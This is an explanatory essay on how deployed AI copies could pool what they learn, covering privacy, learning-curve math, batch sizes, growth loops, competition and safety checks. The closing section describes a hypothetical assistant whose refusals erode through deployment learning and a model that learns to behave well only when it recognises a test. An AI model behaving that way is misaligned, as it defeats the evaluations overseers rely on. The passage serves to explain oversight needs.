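In federated learning, customers keep their records and send the provider only weight changes. This is useful when a law or contract forbids a customer, such as a hospital, to release its records, or when customers don't trust the provider to store them. It also reduces what a break-in at the provider would expose.

But the weight changes can reveal the records behind them. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and sentences from gradients alone. Cryptographic methods can hide each customer's change from the provider by revealing only the sum of all the changes. The finished model may still have memorised something from the records, so the provider would also need the noise from the previous formula. Federated learning also makes false lessons harder to trace, since the provider can't inspect the records behind a suspicious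 change.

Written lessons can also expose a customer's private data. In one of FedSkillGit's tests, Lan and colleagues checked each client's proposed edits and notes for private values from that client's data. Without cleaning, only 33% passed at the first attempt. After a model replaced names and other identifying details with placeholders, 81% passed, and the rest went back for more cleaning. The check looks for values on a fixed list, so it could miss a description that identifies a customer without naming them.

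### Who lets providers train on their work

Whether a provider may pool a customer's experience depends largely on the type of account. OpenAI may train on personal chats if the user's settings allow it, but doesn't train on business workspaces by default. Anthropic introduced a similar division in August 2025, when it asked people on personal plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The change didn't apply to its business plans. In 2025, Google could use chats from personal Gemini accounts to improve its models unless the user turned off a setting, but it needed permission to train on the content of Workspace, its product for organisations.

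Coding tools have followed the same pattern. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would train on individual Copilot users' sessions unless they opted out, but exempted business and enterprise plans. Cursor's privacy mode, which prevents training on a user's code, was on by default for teams in 2025. Companies often revise such terms, so some details may have changed.

Under terms like these, providers can pool experience from personal accounts much more easily than experience from firms, but most of the long, specialised work that Patel wants models to learn from takes place inside firms. He expects providers to offer discounts for permission to train, especially for difficult and economically important work, and perhaps to withhold their best models from firms that refuse. He compares the discounts to Google giving away its search engine.

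Discounts will probably persuade small firms first, because they gain the most from other customers' lessons, as in the earlier delivery example. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in website navigation. Sharing added 4.1 points when users had no experience of the sites they were tested on, 1.3 points when they had such experience for about half of the tasks, and nothing when they had it for nearly all. The firms with the most experience to offer would therefore gain the least from sharing, and a provider might have to pay them mainly for giving up secrecy.

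A firm's agreement may not be enough, since its records also contain information about shoppers or patients who never dealt with the provider. If the firm changes its mind, the provider can delete a shared note the same day, but reliably removing a lesson from the weights usually means retraining without the firm's records. Refusing to sell the best model to firms that won't share their records could put more pressure on them than offering a discount for sharing, but only until a competitor offers a model that is about as good without that condition.

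## How much does each additional copy add?

How much a provider should offer a firm for permission to train on its work depends on what the copies working there would learn that the rest of the fleet hasn't. In December 2025, Patel guessed, without offering data, that each additional copy would add less as the fleet grew. He expected the first thousand agents working as consultants to each learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of deployed copies, so that every tenfold increase in copies would cut the remaining errors by the same factor.

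One reply is that many jobs involve many different situations that each arise rarely. In a field such as AI research, even the billionth copy might encounter something important that no other copy had seen. This is consistent with Patel's power law, because a power law can be steep or nearly flat.

### How often a copy meets something new

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a very simple learner, which remembers every situation it has met and fails only on new ones. Suppose the k-th most common situation has a probability p_k proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1. After n observations, the chance that the next situation is new is

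Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n,

because situation k must be absent from all n observations and then occur. Most of this sum comes from situations with a probability near 1/n. The learner has almost certainly met the more common ones already, and the much rarer ones seldom come up. For large n, the chance falls roughly as

n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

A smaller a means a longer tail. The table gives the approximate chance that the next situation is new for two values of a.

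| Observations so far | a = 2 | a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 6.8% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.002% | 1.7% |

Going from a thousand observations to a million cuts the chance about 32-fold if a is 2, but only about 4-fold if a is 1.25.

The same formula applies to Patel's question about the millionth copy. Suppose each copy handles 1,000 tasks and the last one starts when the others have finished, so the fleet has already pooled almost a billion observations. With a = 2, the last copy would meet 0.02 new situations on average, so only about one such copy in 46 would meet any. With a = 1.25, the average would be about 17.

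The tail could also be shorter than in either column. If a job consists of 1,000 equally common situations, the chance that the next observation is a new situation falls exponentially, to about 0.005% after 10,000 observations. Most of the value of a large fleet would then be gone after its first few hours of work.

In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) derives the same power law from a more general model. He argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and much less on the learner. If he is right, one AI model could have a steep curve for refunds and a flat one for consulting, and no single exponent would settle Patel's conjecture.

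Novikov also distinguishes the chance that at least one member of a group has mastered the next situation from the chance that every member has. Perfect pooling would make these chances equal. With a = 2, a thousand copies that had each handled 1,000 tasks would face a new situation 2.2% of the time if they learned alone and 0.07% if they pooled everything.

There seems to be no published estimate of *a* for any whole job. Hutter notes that word frequencies in text follow this kind of distribution, and that the error of large neural networks falls with the amount of training data as a power law with an exponent below 1/2. In his model, such an exponent corresponds to a value of *a* below 2. This is weak evidence that language in general has a long tail, but a shop's refunds may cover a far narrower range of situations.

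The simple learner never generalises, whereas a language model can correctly handle many situations it has never encountered, so the table probably overstates how often a copy would fail. The simple learner also learns from a single encounter, whereas current models may need hundreds. If a model needs r encounters with a situation, the exponent stays the same, but the fleet needs somewhat more than r times as many observations to be prepared for the same share of tasks. With a = 2 and r = 200, a million observations would leave the model unprepared for 1.1% of tasks instead of 0.07%. Additional copies therefore stay useful for longer when the model learns slowly.

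More observations can't make up for forgetting. In one version of Novikov's model, the learner masters an unmastered situation with probability w each time it encounters one, and forgets a mastered one with probability u. The share of situations it has mastered then levels off at w/(w + u). If w is 0.9 and u is 0.1, the limit is 90%, and a larger fleet only reaches it sooner.

### What the rare situations are worth

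How often something new turns up doesn't determine how much it matters. Patel thinks a worker does about a hundred things a day that need judgement. With a = 2, an agent that draws on a thousand observations would meet about two unfamiliar situations a day, and one that draws on a million would meet one every two weeks. An employer might let the second agent work alone but not the first. With a = 1.25, the same increase in observations would reduce unfamiliar situations from 27 a day to seven. The agent would probably still need a supervisor, even though the absolute improvement is much larger.

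Rare situations may also cost more when they go wrong. An unusual reason for returning boots might cost a shop the price of the boots, while an unusual fraud scheme might cost it thousands of times as much. If the cost of being unprepared for the k-th situation grows in proportion to k^b, with b below a − 1, the expected cost falls as

n^(−(1 − (1 + b)/a)).

With a = 2 and b = 0.5, a thousand times as many observations cut the expected cost only 5.6-fold, compared with 32-fold when every situation costs the same. If rare situations cost less than common ones, with b = −0.5, the expected cost falls 178-fold. Even an exact count of the new situations that the millionth copy would meet is therefore not enough to determine whether that copy is worth having.

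A large fleet is most valuable when a problem is harmful and very rare, but copies can learn to handle it from only a few examples. Suppose a fraud scheme affects one refund in ten million. A copy that handles 100 refunds a day would meet it once in 274 years. A million copies would meet it ten times a day, and if one of them recognised it, that copy could warn the rest through a shared note before most shops lost any money.

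### A million copies for a day and one copy for a million days

A million copies working for one day do as much work as one copy working for a million days, or about 2,700 years. For lessons like the date format, the million copies are much better, because they can encounter a million situations at once. But the single copy can use what it learned on one day to decide what to try on the next.

Suppose a procedure requires 100 decisions in a row. Each has ten options, only one of which works, and a wrong choice ends that day's attempt. One copy working alone can eliminate at least one option a day, so it will complete the procedure within 901 days. A million copies can try every possible combination for the first six decisions on the first day, but hardly any will get further. If they pool their results each night, they will need about 17 days. A thousand copies would get three decisions further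 each day and need about 34 days, so using a thousand times as many copies only halves the time.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves a general result of this kind. In this 2022 paper, a deployment means collecting data with a plan fixed in advance and then revising the plan. If a task has H steps and each deployment collects N attempts, there are tasks for which any method needs a number of deployments of order

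H / log_d(NH)

to be reliably close to the best result, where d measures the complexity of the task. The proof assumes that N is at most a polynomial in quantities such as H and d, so the provider can't simply try every possible sequence. The number of copies appears only inside the logarithm, while the length of the task counts in full.

This is a worst case, and many long jobs are easier. A developer can often practise the last part of a task without repeating the first, for example by saving a half-finished program and having a thousand copies continue from there. A fleet that works for many customers also has projects at every stage, so some copies can learn to finish a building project while others learn to start one. But more copies can't make the result of any one project arrive sooner.

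Providers can shorten some of these waits by learning from unfinished work. In *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning from Customer Interactions*, Silver, Newnham and colleagues (2013) studied a company that deals with many customers in parallel and wants to maximise revenue, satisfaction or loyalty. Its dealings with a customer may last months, so waiting for them to end would waste what it could learn in the meantime. The researchers used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an earlier prediction towards a later one without waiting for the final outcome. If a certain email makes a customer less likely to renew, the company can learn to stop sending it before her contract ends.

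Silver and colleagues tested the method in simulations built from 300,000 customer records. The approach suits a fleet of agents well, but it relies on good predictions of the final result, and someone still has to observe enough completed contracts to learn which early signs predict it. The paper gives no formula for how much faster the company learns with each additional customer.

### What larger batches buy

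Training adds another limit, even when all the tasks are short. A larger batch of examples gives a less noisy estimate of which way to move the weights, but once the noise is small, more examples barely improve it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that the number of updates S needed to reach a given performance roughly follows

S = S_min (1 + B_crit / B),

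where B is the number of examples in each batch, S_min is the smallest possible number of updates, and B_crit is the critical batch size. Well below B_crit, doubling the batch almost halves the number of updates. Far above it, doubling the batch does almost nothing. The table uses S_min = 1,000 and B_crit = 10,000.

| Examples per update | Updates needed | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 11 million |
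| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 million |
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 110 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 1.01 billion |

If updates come every five hours, as at Cursor, 2,000 updates would take about 14 months. A fleet a hundred times as large could put a million examples into each update and finish in seven months, but it would use fifty times as much data.

The provider could also keep the smaller batch and update more often. If four of the five hours are spent collecting examples and one is spent training and testing, the larger fleet would collect 10,000 examples in under three minutes. Each round would take just over an hour, and 2,000 rounds would take 87 days. Adding more copies would then help little, because training and testing would already take up nearly all of each round.

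McCandlish and colleagues relate the critical batch size to how much the gradients of individual examples differ compared with their average. This ratio rises during training because a better model has less left to learn from a typical example. They also expected it to be larger in complicated reinforcement-learning tasks, where luck affects the outcome and it is hard to tell which action earned the reward. Developers had used batches of more than a million time steps to train an agent for the video game Dota 2, compared with tens of thousands of images for an image classifier. A fleet doing varied work with unreliable feedback might therefore benefit from very large batches, and from larger ones as the model improved.

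In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested different batch sizes on a current language model. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. Every run used the same number of chips. The table shows roughly what it took to reach 77% on two sets of competition problems.

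| Problems per update | Updates | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch to as many as 1,024 problems, or 8,192 attempts, per update did not raise the total number of attempts the model needed. With eight times as many attempts per update, it needed an eighth as many updates. Beyond that batch size, the model needed 1.6 times as many attempts in total. Li and colleagues increased the size of each training step in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without increasing the step size, the model needed 67% more attempts.

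This is good evidence that thousands of parallel attempts can be fully useful in reinforcement learning, but it shows only roughly where the limit is. The team checked performance at intervals and adjusted only the step size, so better tuning might make larger batches efficient. The training set had just 4,853 problems, so the largest updates used a large part of it at once. The experiment measured the value of more attempts at a limited set of problems, whereas an additional customer may bring problems that nobody else has.

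### Copies that try the same thing

A larger fleet also learns less than its size suggests if its copies all make the same choices. Suppose the payment tool starts to reject refunds, and the model assigns a 95% probability to one workaround being right. If each copy picks a workaround according to these probabilities, about 950 of a thousand copies will try the same one. A workaround with a probability of one in 100,000 will probably go untried, even if it is the only one that works.

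In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) studied agents that explore the same environment at the same time and share every observation immediately. They argue that efficient exploration requires agents to use new information as it arrives, carry a plan through long enough to learn from it, and try different things.

In one simulation, each agent chose among ten paths and found out the reward only at the end. The agents expected the same average reward from each path but were slightly less certain about some than others. A standard method for a single agent favours uncertain options because they might be very good. When many agents used this method, they all took the most uncertain path until they had learned enough about it, then all took the next. The method needed 100,000 agents to match the average result of 100 agents that spread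 themselves out.

In another simulation, agents had to find out which end of a long chain held a reward. Some picked a plausible guess at random and picked again at every step, so they kept turning back and rarely reached either end. Adding more of these agents didn't improve the average result.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution gives each agent a random seed that it keeps throughout. The seed determines which plausible version of the environment the agent acts on, and new observations from any agent update that version. Agents with different seeds make different choices, but each follows a consistent plan.

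The thousandfold difference comes from a problem designed to expose the weakness. On a harder task, where 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding route through a network of 100 points, the method that favours uncertainty lost 49.9% more reward than the seeded agents, and the method that made a new guess at every step lost 191% more. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extended seeding to larger problems.

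Copies of a language model already vary somewhat, because their output is partly random and they serve different customers. A provider could add variety by giving groups of copies different instructions, such as which workaround to try first. But some customers would then get an approach that the model rates as worse, for the benefit of everyone else. A retailer whose copies handle real refunds may reasonably object.

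Copies that share weights also tend to share mistakes, which matters when they judge their own work. Suppose a provider averages the ratings that N copies give to a new refund procedure, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average is then as accurate as one from

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.01, a thousand copies are worth 91 independent judges, and a million are worth 100. No number of copies can exceed 1/ρ. Evidence from outside the model, such as the payment tool's own error message, doesn't share these mistakes.

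### When N copies learn N times as fast

Under some conditions, N agents learning together can converge N times as fast as one. *Federated Stochastic Approximation under Markov Noise and Heterogeneity* (2022) proves this for federated versions of several standard reinforcement-learning methods. The result holds even though each agent's successive observations depend on one another, and even if agents make several updates between merges.

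*Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) measures learning by regret, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. When M agents work in identical environments, the paper's upper limit on average regret per agent falls as 1/√M, so the limit for a hundred agents is about a tenth of the limit for one agent working alone. This is still a speed-up proportional to M, because the error in such problems typically falls with the square root of the number of observations, and M agents collect observations M times as fast.

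The conditions on these results rule out treating a million copies for a day as equivalent to one copy for a million days. *Federated Q-Learning* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves a proportional speed-up only for agents that have worked for long enough. One day may be far too short for a task with many steps, such as the example with 100 decisions.

The environments also have to stay similar as the number of agents grows. *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) allows each agent its own environment, but its proof requires the measures of how environments differ to remain constant. The researchers tested the result on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They duplicated two versions with different pole lengths to get 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 agents, and training time improved almost in proportion to the number of agents.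 In a real fleet, this would be like adding copies at the same two retailers, but a provider that signs up new customers usually adds new differences too.

*Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) obtains an N-fold speed-up with N agents, even when their environments differ. It assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that the gradient at a poor policy is always large enough to keep training from getting stuck there. Nobody has shown that this holds for a deployed large language model. The method also looks for the policy with the highest average reward across all the agents, which may serve an unusual customer badly no matter how quickly it is found.

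The gain also depends on how often the agents pool their results. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied k players trying to find the best of several options, such as the apology wording that leads to the fewest complaints. If the players pool their results only once, at the end, they learn about √k times as fast as one player, and in general no method that pools only once can do better. If they pool repeatedly, they can learn about k times as fast. The number of pooling rounds they need grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is how far from the best their final choice may be.

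For 10,000 copies, pooling once would therefore give roughly a hundredfold speed-up, while about seven rounds would give roughly the full 10,000-fold speed-up if ε is 0.01. These figures leave out logarithmic factors, but the difference is large. Copies that pool several times can stop testing bad wordings as soon as the fleet has enough evidence against them, while copies that pool once keep testing wordings that others have already ruled out. For choices this simple, a provider could get most of the benefit without updating every few hours.

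### The missing curve for deployed models

The closest measurements from physical work come from the robot fleets. Larger fleets usually did better, but four robots learned to restock groceries only 2.4 times as fast as one. Those studies covered at most 96 robots and a handful of tasks, so they can't show what the millionth copy of an office agent would learn.

No one seems to have published a curve showing how the performance of frontier language models changes with the number of deployed copies. Cursor's published results don't show how its gains depended on the number of users. The experiments with shared notes and programs used ten or fewer clients, and Li and colleagues varied the number of attempts at exam problems. Patel's conjecture therefore remains untested for the agents he had in mind.

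A provider could test it by training the same starting model on the work of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies. Every copy should contribute the same number of tasks, and a second series should keep the total number of tasks fixed, to separate the value of more copies from the value of more data. Each version would then attempt new tasks from customers who contributed nothing. A curve of the form

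error = e₀ + cN^(−β)

would allow for errors e₀ that no amount of pooled experience can remove. If β is 0.5, ten times as many copies cut the rest of the error 3.2-fold. If it is 0.2, they cut it 1.6-fold. The provider should also weight each error by its cost, since the curve for serious failures may have a different slope from the curve for all failures.

A third series should compare equal amounts of work divided differently between copies and days, such as 100,000 copies working for one day and 1,000 copies working for 100 days with an update every night. If the shorter run did about as well, the fleet would mostly be learning lessons that copies can gather in parallel. If the longer run did much better, time would matter more than the number of copies. The test would have to cover several kinds of work, because results for refunds may be a poor guide to consulting.

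Measuring the rare failures would take a very large test. If a model fails on 0.07% of tasks, estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value requires about 140,000 test tasks. The provider of a support agent could probably collect that many tasks in a day. A provider of agents that manage building projects might not see that many completed projects in years.

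## What fleet-wide learning implies for capability growth and competition

In the June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that contains the saxophone example, Patel argued that a model that merges what its copies learn in different jobs might quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, even if nobody improved its algorithms any further. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and his later question to Sutskever was based on it. His argument depends on models first being able to learn on the job as well as people do, which he gave an even chance of happening by 2032.

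Most discussion of an intelligence explosion concerns a different process, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps design a better one. This could happen entirely inside one company's data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sees signs that AI already speeds up some of this work. It found that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very demanding code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Patel's process instead depends on customers and can go no faster than their work does.

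### Automated research first, or practice first

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He and Patel disagreed mainly about when online learning, in which a model updates while it is in use, would arrive. Kokotajlo gave it an even chance by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become better than any human at coding early that year, and AI research to speed up so much that an advance due in 2032 at the normal pace would come a few months after that milestone. *AI 2027* describes a gradual change. Until developers find a better method, they fine-tune the model on new data, first every week and then every day, and a growing share of the data comes from the model's own work.

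In this account, fast AI research is already driving progress by the time it produces pooled experience. Greenblatt also expects full automation of AI research to come before models learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. Another reader asked whether developers could automate research on self-driving construction trucks with only code and synthetic data, since recordings from building sites are scarce.

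Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more generally that models become good at what they practise, and that for most work AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The internet contains a great deal of code, but for most jobs it contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Even a model that learned ten times as much from each example would gain nothing where no examples exist.

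Reed gives two reasons why simulations can't fill the gap. First, a model working in isolation can't tell whether success in a simulation means success outside it. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until real people make their choices. For example, a retailer can't look up which new returns policy its shoppers will prefer, because they haven't yet chosen. Reed concludes that superintelligence across many fields will require slow and expensive work in the real economy.

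Reed admits that part of the argument is a guess, and the argument is much stronger for some fields than for others. It fits selling, managing and negotiating, where success depends on how people respond, but not mathematics or much of programming, where a program can check the answer. Reed also doubts that isolated AI researchers could develop a good method of continual learning, because they would lack varied problems to test it on. This is less convincing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which tests whether a model improves by repeatedly playing the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. A lab could compare learning methods on many such games without any customers. Kokotajlo could therefore be right that automated research will produce a good learner, even if Reed is also right that the learner must then do most jobs before it becomes good at them.

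### An illustrative growth loop

A simple model shows what Patel's explosion would require. Suppose a model's capability C depends on the fleet's accumulated experience E:

C = E^α.

A better model attracts more work, so new experience arrives at the rate

dE/dt = kC^β = kE^(αβ),

where k is a constant. One could define C as the number of tasks the model completes per failure. In that case α describes how quickly failures become rarer with experience, and the long-tailed job with a = 1.25 in the earlier table gives α = 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. Ten times as much experience then makes the model only 1.6 times as capable. β describes how strongly capability attracts work. If β is 2, a model that is twice as capable gets four times as much work. These values are illustrative, not estimates for a real fleet.

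When αβ is below 1, capability eventually grows as

C ∝ t^(α / (1 − αβ)).

With α = 0.2 and β = 2, the exponent is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. When αβ equals 1, growth is exponential. The equation gives infinite capability at a finite date only when αβ exceeds 1. In practice, this means growth speeds up until something outside the equation stops it.

The table uses α = 0.2 and assumes that the fleet would double its experience in its first month if its rate of work stayed constant.

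| β | αβ | Time until capability doubles | Time until it quadruples | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31 months | 85 years | As t^0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 12 months | 9 years | As t^0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.5 months | 7 months | Exponential |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.5 months | 3.8 months | Infinite after 5 months |

With β = 2, the feedback helps a lot, but each doubling still takes much longer than the one before. Runaway growth requires β to exceed 5, so a model that became twice as capable would have to attract more than 32 times as much work. If α is 0.5, β only has to exceed 2. But an α of 0.5 describes a job with fewer rare situations, and runaway growth there means only that the model soon almost never fails at that job, though it may be no better at any other.

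Capability can also grow exponentially without strong feedback. If the provider doubles its fleet every year for other reasons, such as cheaper chips, then k doubles every year. With α = 0.2 and β = 2, capability eventually grows by about 26% a year. AI research could also raise k. If a new method let the model learn ten times as much from every task, k would be ten times as large and the model would be about 2.2 times as capable at any later date.

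### What limits β

More demand brings more experience only if the provider can run more copies. If its chips are already in full use, a model that is twice as good won't let it handle four times as many tasks. The provider can raise prices and buy more chips, but installing them takes time. Learning uses chips too. Greenblatt pointed out that if learning efficiently from each example takes a lot of computing, Patel's explosion might not be rapid. He put a human lifetime's computation at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. A method that matched people in how efficiently it used both examples and computing would therefore produce vastly superhuman models almost at once. Greenblatt inferred that the first methods will be less efficient than people in their use of examples, computing, or both.

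The number of tasks is also limited. A better refund agent doesn't make shoppers return more purchases, so once the fleet handles every refund, β for refunds is zero and further growth has to come from other kinds of work. That work may arrive in jumps, because an employer that won't leave a payroll agent unsupervised at 99% accuracy might do so at 99.99%. A single value of β would be too low during a jump and too high afterwards.

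A provider may also win work that it isn't allowed to learn from. If a better model attracts mainly large firms, and these firms refuse to let the provider train on their sessions, its revenue could grow much faster than its experience.

A delay before outcomes are known changes the equation itself. If the provider learns how a task turned out only after a time D, then

dE/dt = kC(t − D)^β.

In this version, capability stays finite at every date, however large αβ is. The work copies have already done determines how much the provider can learn in the next period of length D, so each period adds only a finite amount. For refunds, D may be a few minutes and make little difference. For building projects that take two years, even a very strong loop would need several two-year rounds.

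### Does the leader pull away?

In December 2025, Patel did not expect the first company with continual learning to gain a runaway lead. He agreed that a company that suddenly solved the problem completely would win, but he expected the first solution to be partial, and competitors to study, copy and slightly improve it. He also expected each additional copy of a model to add less than earlier ones. Other supposedly self-reinforcing advantages, such as user engagement with chatbots, he noted, hadn't stopped the leading companies from overtaking one another every month or so. He suggested that staff moving between companies, rumours or reverse engineering might explain this.

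*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) predicts that the returns to being ahead will accelerate. The company with the best model would get more users and harder work, learn from its users' feedback, and improve further.

The two arguments are partly compatible because they concern different assets. A competitor may be able to infer a learning method from a product's behavior, but that doesn't give it the experience of a million copies. But the August essay doesn't address Patel's earlier point about diminishing returns. With α = 0.2, a leader with ten times its competitor's experience fails about 37% less often. Many customers would pay for that, but others would accept the weaker model at a lower price.

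The growth loop can also describe two providers that compete for a fixed amount of work. Suppose they divide it in the ratio (C₁/C₂)^β. New experience then reaches them in the ratio

(E₁/E₂)^(αβ).

If αβ is below 1, this ratio is closer to 1 than the ratio of their past experience, so the lead shrinks; if αβ is above 1, it grows. With α = 0.2, β must again exceed 5 for the lead to grow, which here means that a model 10% more capable than its competitor gets more than 1.6 times as much work. This is quite plausible where customers can switch in an afternoon. A leader could therefore extend its lead over competitors even if the total amount of work were too small for runaway growth in capability.

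Economists have studied similar loops in other industries. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model competition between firms that improve their products by learning from customer data. In their model, learning makes a product more valuable to buyers, rather than cheaper to produce as in older models of learning by doing. It also lets a firm adapt the product to each customer and improve it while customers are still using it.

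As Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?*, pooled experience often protects a leader less than one might expect. A smart thermostat quickly learns when its owner wants the house warm, so a new competitor needs only a modest amount of data to catch up. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving, but most of its value comes from handling rare events, which take far more driving to learn. An AI agent that handles refunds is probably more like the thermostat, while one that has to recognise unusual fraud is more like the driver-assistance system.

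Competitors can also copy improvements they can see. Anyone who watches the refund agent at work can learn the right date format without handling any refunds, but can't easily see how it decides which shoppers need a human. A company with less data may also have more left to learn. If so, each new customer improves its product more, so it can afford larger discounts. A newcomer with a better learning method may overtake a leader with more experience.

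In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning within one user from learning across users, a distinction similar to that between local adaptation and central pooling. Within-user learning discourages existing customers from leaving but doesn't help the company win new ones. Across-user learning improves the product for new customers too. They find that the two together protect a company best, which gives AI providers a commercial reason to offer both. They also warn that forcing leading companies to share data could have unintended effects and leave customers worse off.

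Reed thinks the scarcity of experience gives more power to organizations that already have experience, such as manufacturers and scientific institutions, and urges them to use that power. AI companies might respond by entering industries themselves to learn without needing another firm's permission.

The record so far favours Patel's December argument. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language models' performance, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

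However, this count is of models, so the same company can be counted several times. Judging by the scores Epoch AI published, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead one after another. Some of the differences were also tiny. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.85 and Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day, scored 155.55, but the uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide. The count also covers a period before frequent live updates were common among leading models. It is some evidence that earlier flywheels gave little lasting protection, but it doesn't test what would happen if deployment became the main way to train a model.

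### Pressure to release models earlier

Patel expects companies to release their best models sooner if the models learn mainly from deployment. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. In a market where models improve mainly through deployment, he argues, a competitor with a slightly worse model could use those four months to learn from customers and overtake Anthropic.

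The illustrative loop suggests that this pressure would be strongest at the start. If capability grows as t^0.33, a provider with eight months of experience is 26% more capable than one with four months, other things being equal. The advantage falls to 6% at 24 months against 20, and to 2% at 60 against 56. A company that gave up four months would therefore lose little in the long run, unless so many customers moved to the better model that the early lead kept growing. Unfortunately, the first months are also when a company knows least about how its model behaves in use.

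A company can also learn before a public release by letting its employees and selected customers use the model. Before Mythos became public, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used a preview version to find and fix vulnerabilities in their software. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, and Epoch AI thinks AI is probably finding them at scale. The delay gave defenders time to repair flaws that attackers might otherwise have used the same model to find. A restricted release offers less varied experience than a public one, but if the provider learns the most from the first thousand copies, it still gets many of the early lessons.

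### Safety checks on a model that keeps changing

Patel also argues that a safety check before release loses much of its meaning if the model changes every day. He would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections, and he thinks writing today's pre-release checks into law would be a mistake.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a safety evaluation could become outdated without anyone attacking the model. In its example, a coding assistant refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, security professionals sometimes object to its refusals, many with good reason. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually learns to give in when people object. It may also learn from these professionals how to exploit vulnerabilities. Interference from new learning can weaken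 its habit of refusing, as it can any older ability.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A smaller model that gained dangerous abilities in use could escape those rules. Responsibility for harm would also become less clear. If an insurance agent's everyday work gradually taught a model to discriminate against some clients, a court would have to divide the blame between the agent, the software company that adapted the model for insurers, and the original developer.

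These problems are serious, but providers can still check a model that learns from its fleet before releasing each update. Cursor already tests each new checkpoint before users receive it. Pooling everyone's lessons in one model makes testing easier in one respect, because the provider has only that model to test. With private forks, Wilf-Townsend warns, there could be at least as many models as users.

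Periodic inspections alone would not be enough, because a model that changes every five hours would go through 144 updates in a 30-day month. The provider therefore needs to test every update automatically and compare each version with the one inspectors approved, not just with the previous version. If the test allowed each update to lower the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points, a month of passing updates could lower it by more than 14 points. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on total drift, with a new evaluation whenever a model exceeds them, and detailed logs of what the model has learned. The provider should also keep test sessions out of the training data, or the model may learn to behave well only when it recognises a test.

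Regulators could require all of this without knowing how future models will learn. Patel's point is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single check before release, but a weaker reason to delay regulation altogether.

The greater danger of central pooling is that one bad lesson can reach every copy. Suppose an update causes harm in one task in 10,000, and a million copies each handle 100 tasks a day. If the provider takes a day to notice the problem and restore the old version, the update will cause harm 10,000 times. If the provider first gives the update to 1% of the copies for a day, that number falls to 100. A fork could also limit the damage to one customer, but its owner might take much longer to notice so few failures.

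Gradual releases work best when harm becomes visible quickly. If an agent starts giving poor advice about pensions, users may not find out for years, and by then every copy will have given it. For this kind of work, a provider may have to update less often and have experts review what the model has learned. That would slow the growth loop, so companies in close competition would have a reason to update more often and review less.

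### Signs that pooled experience is driving progress

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. If scores began to rise faster, pooled experience could be the cause, but so could more chips or automated AI research.

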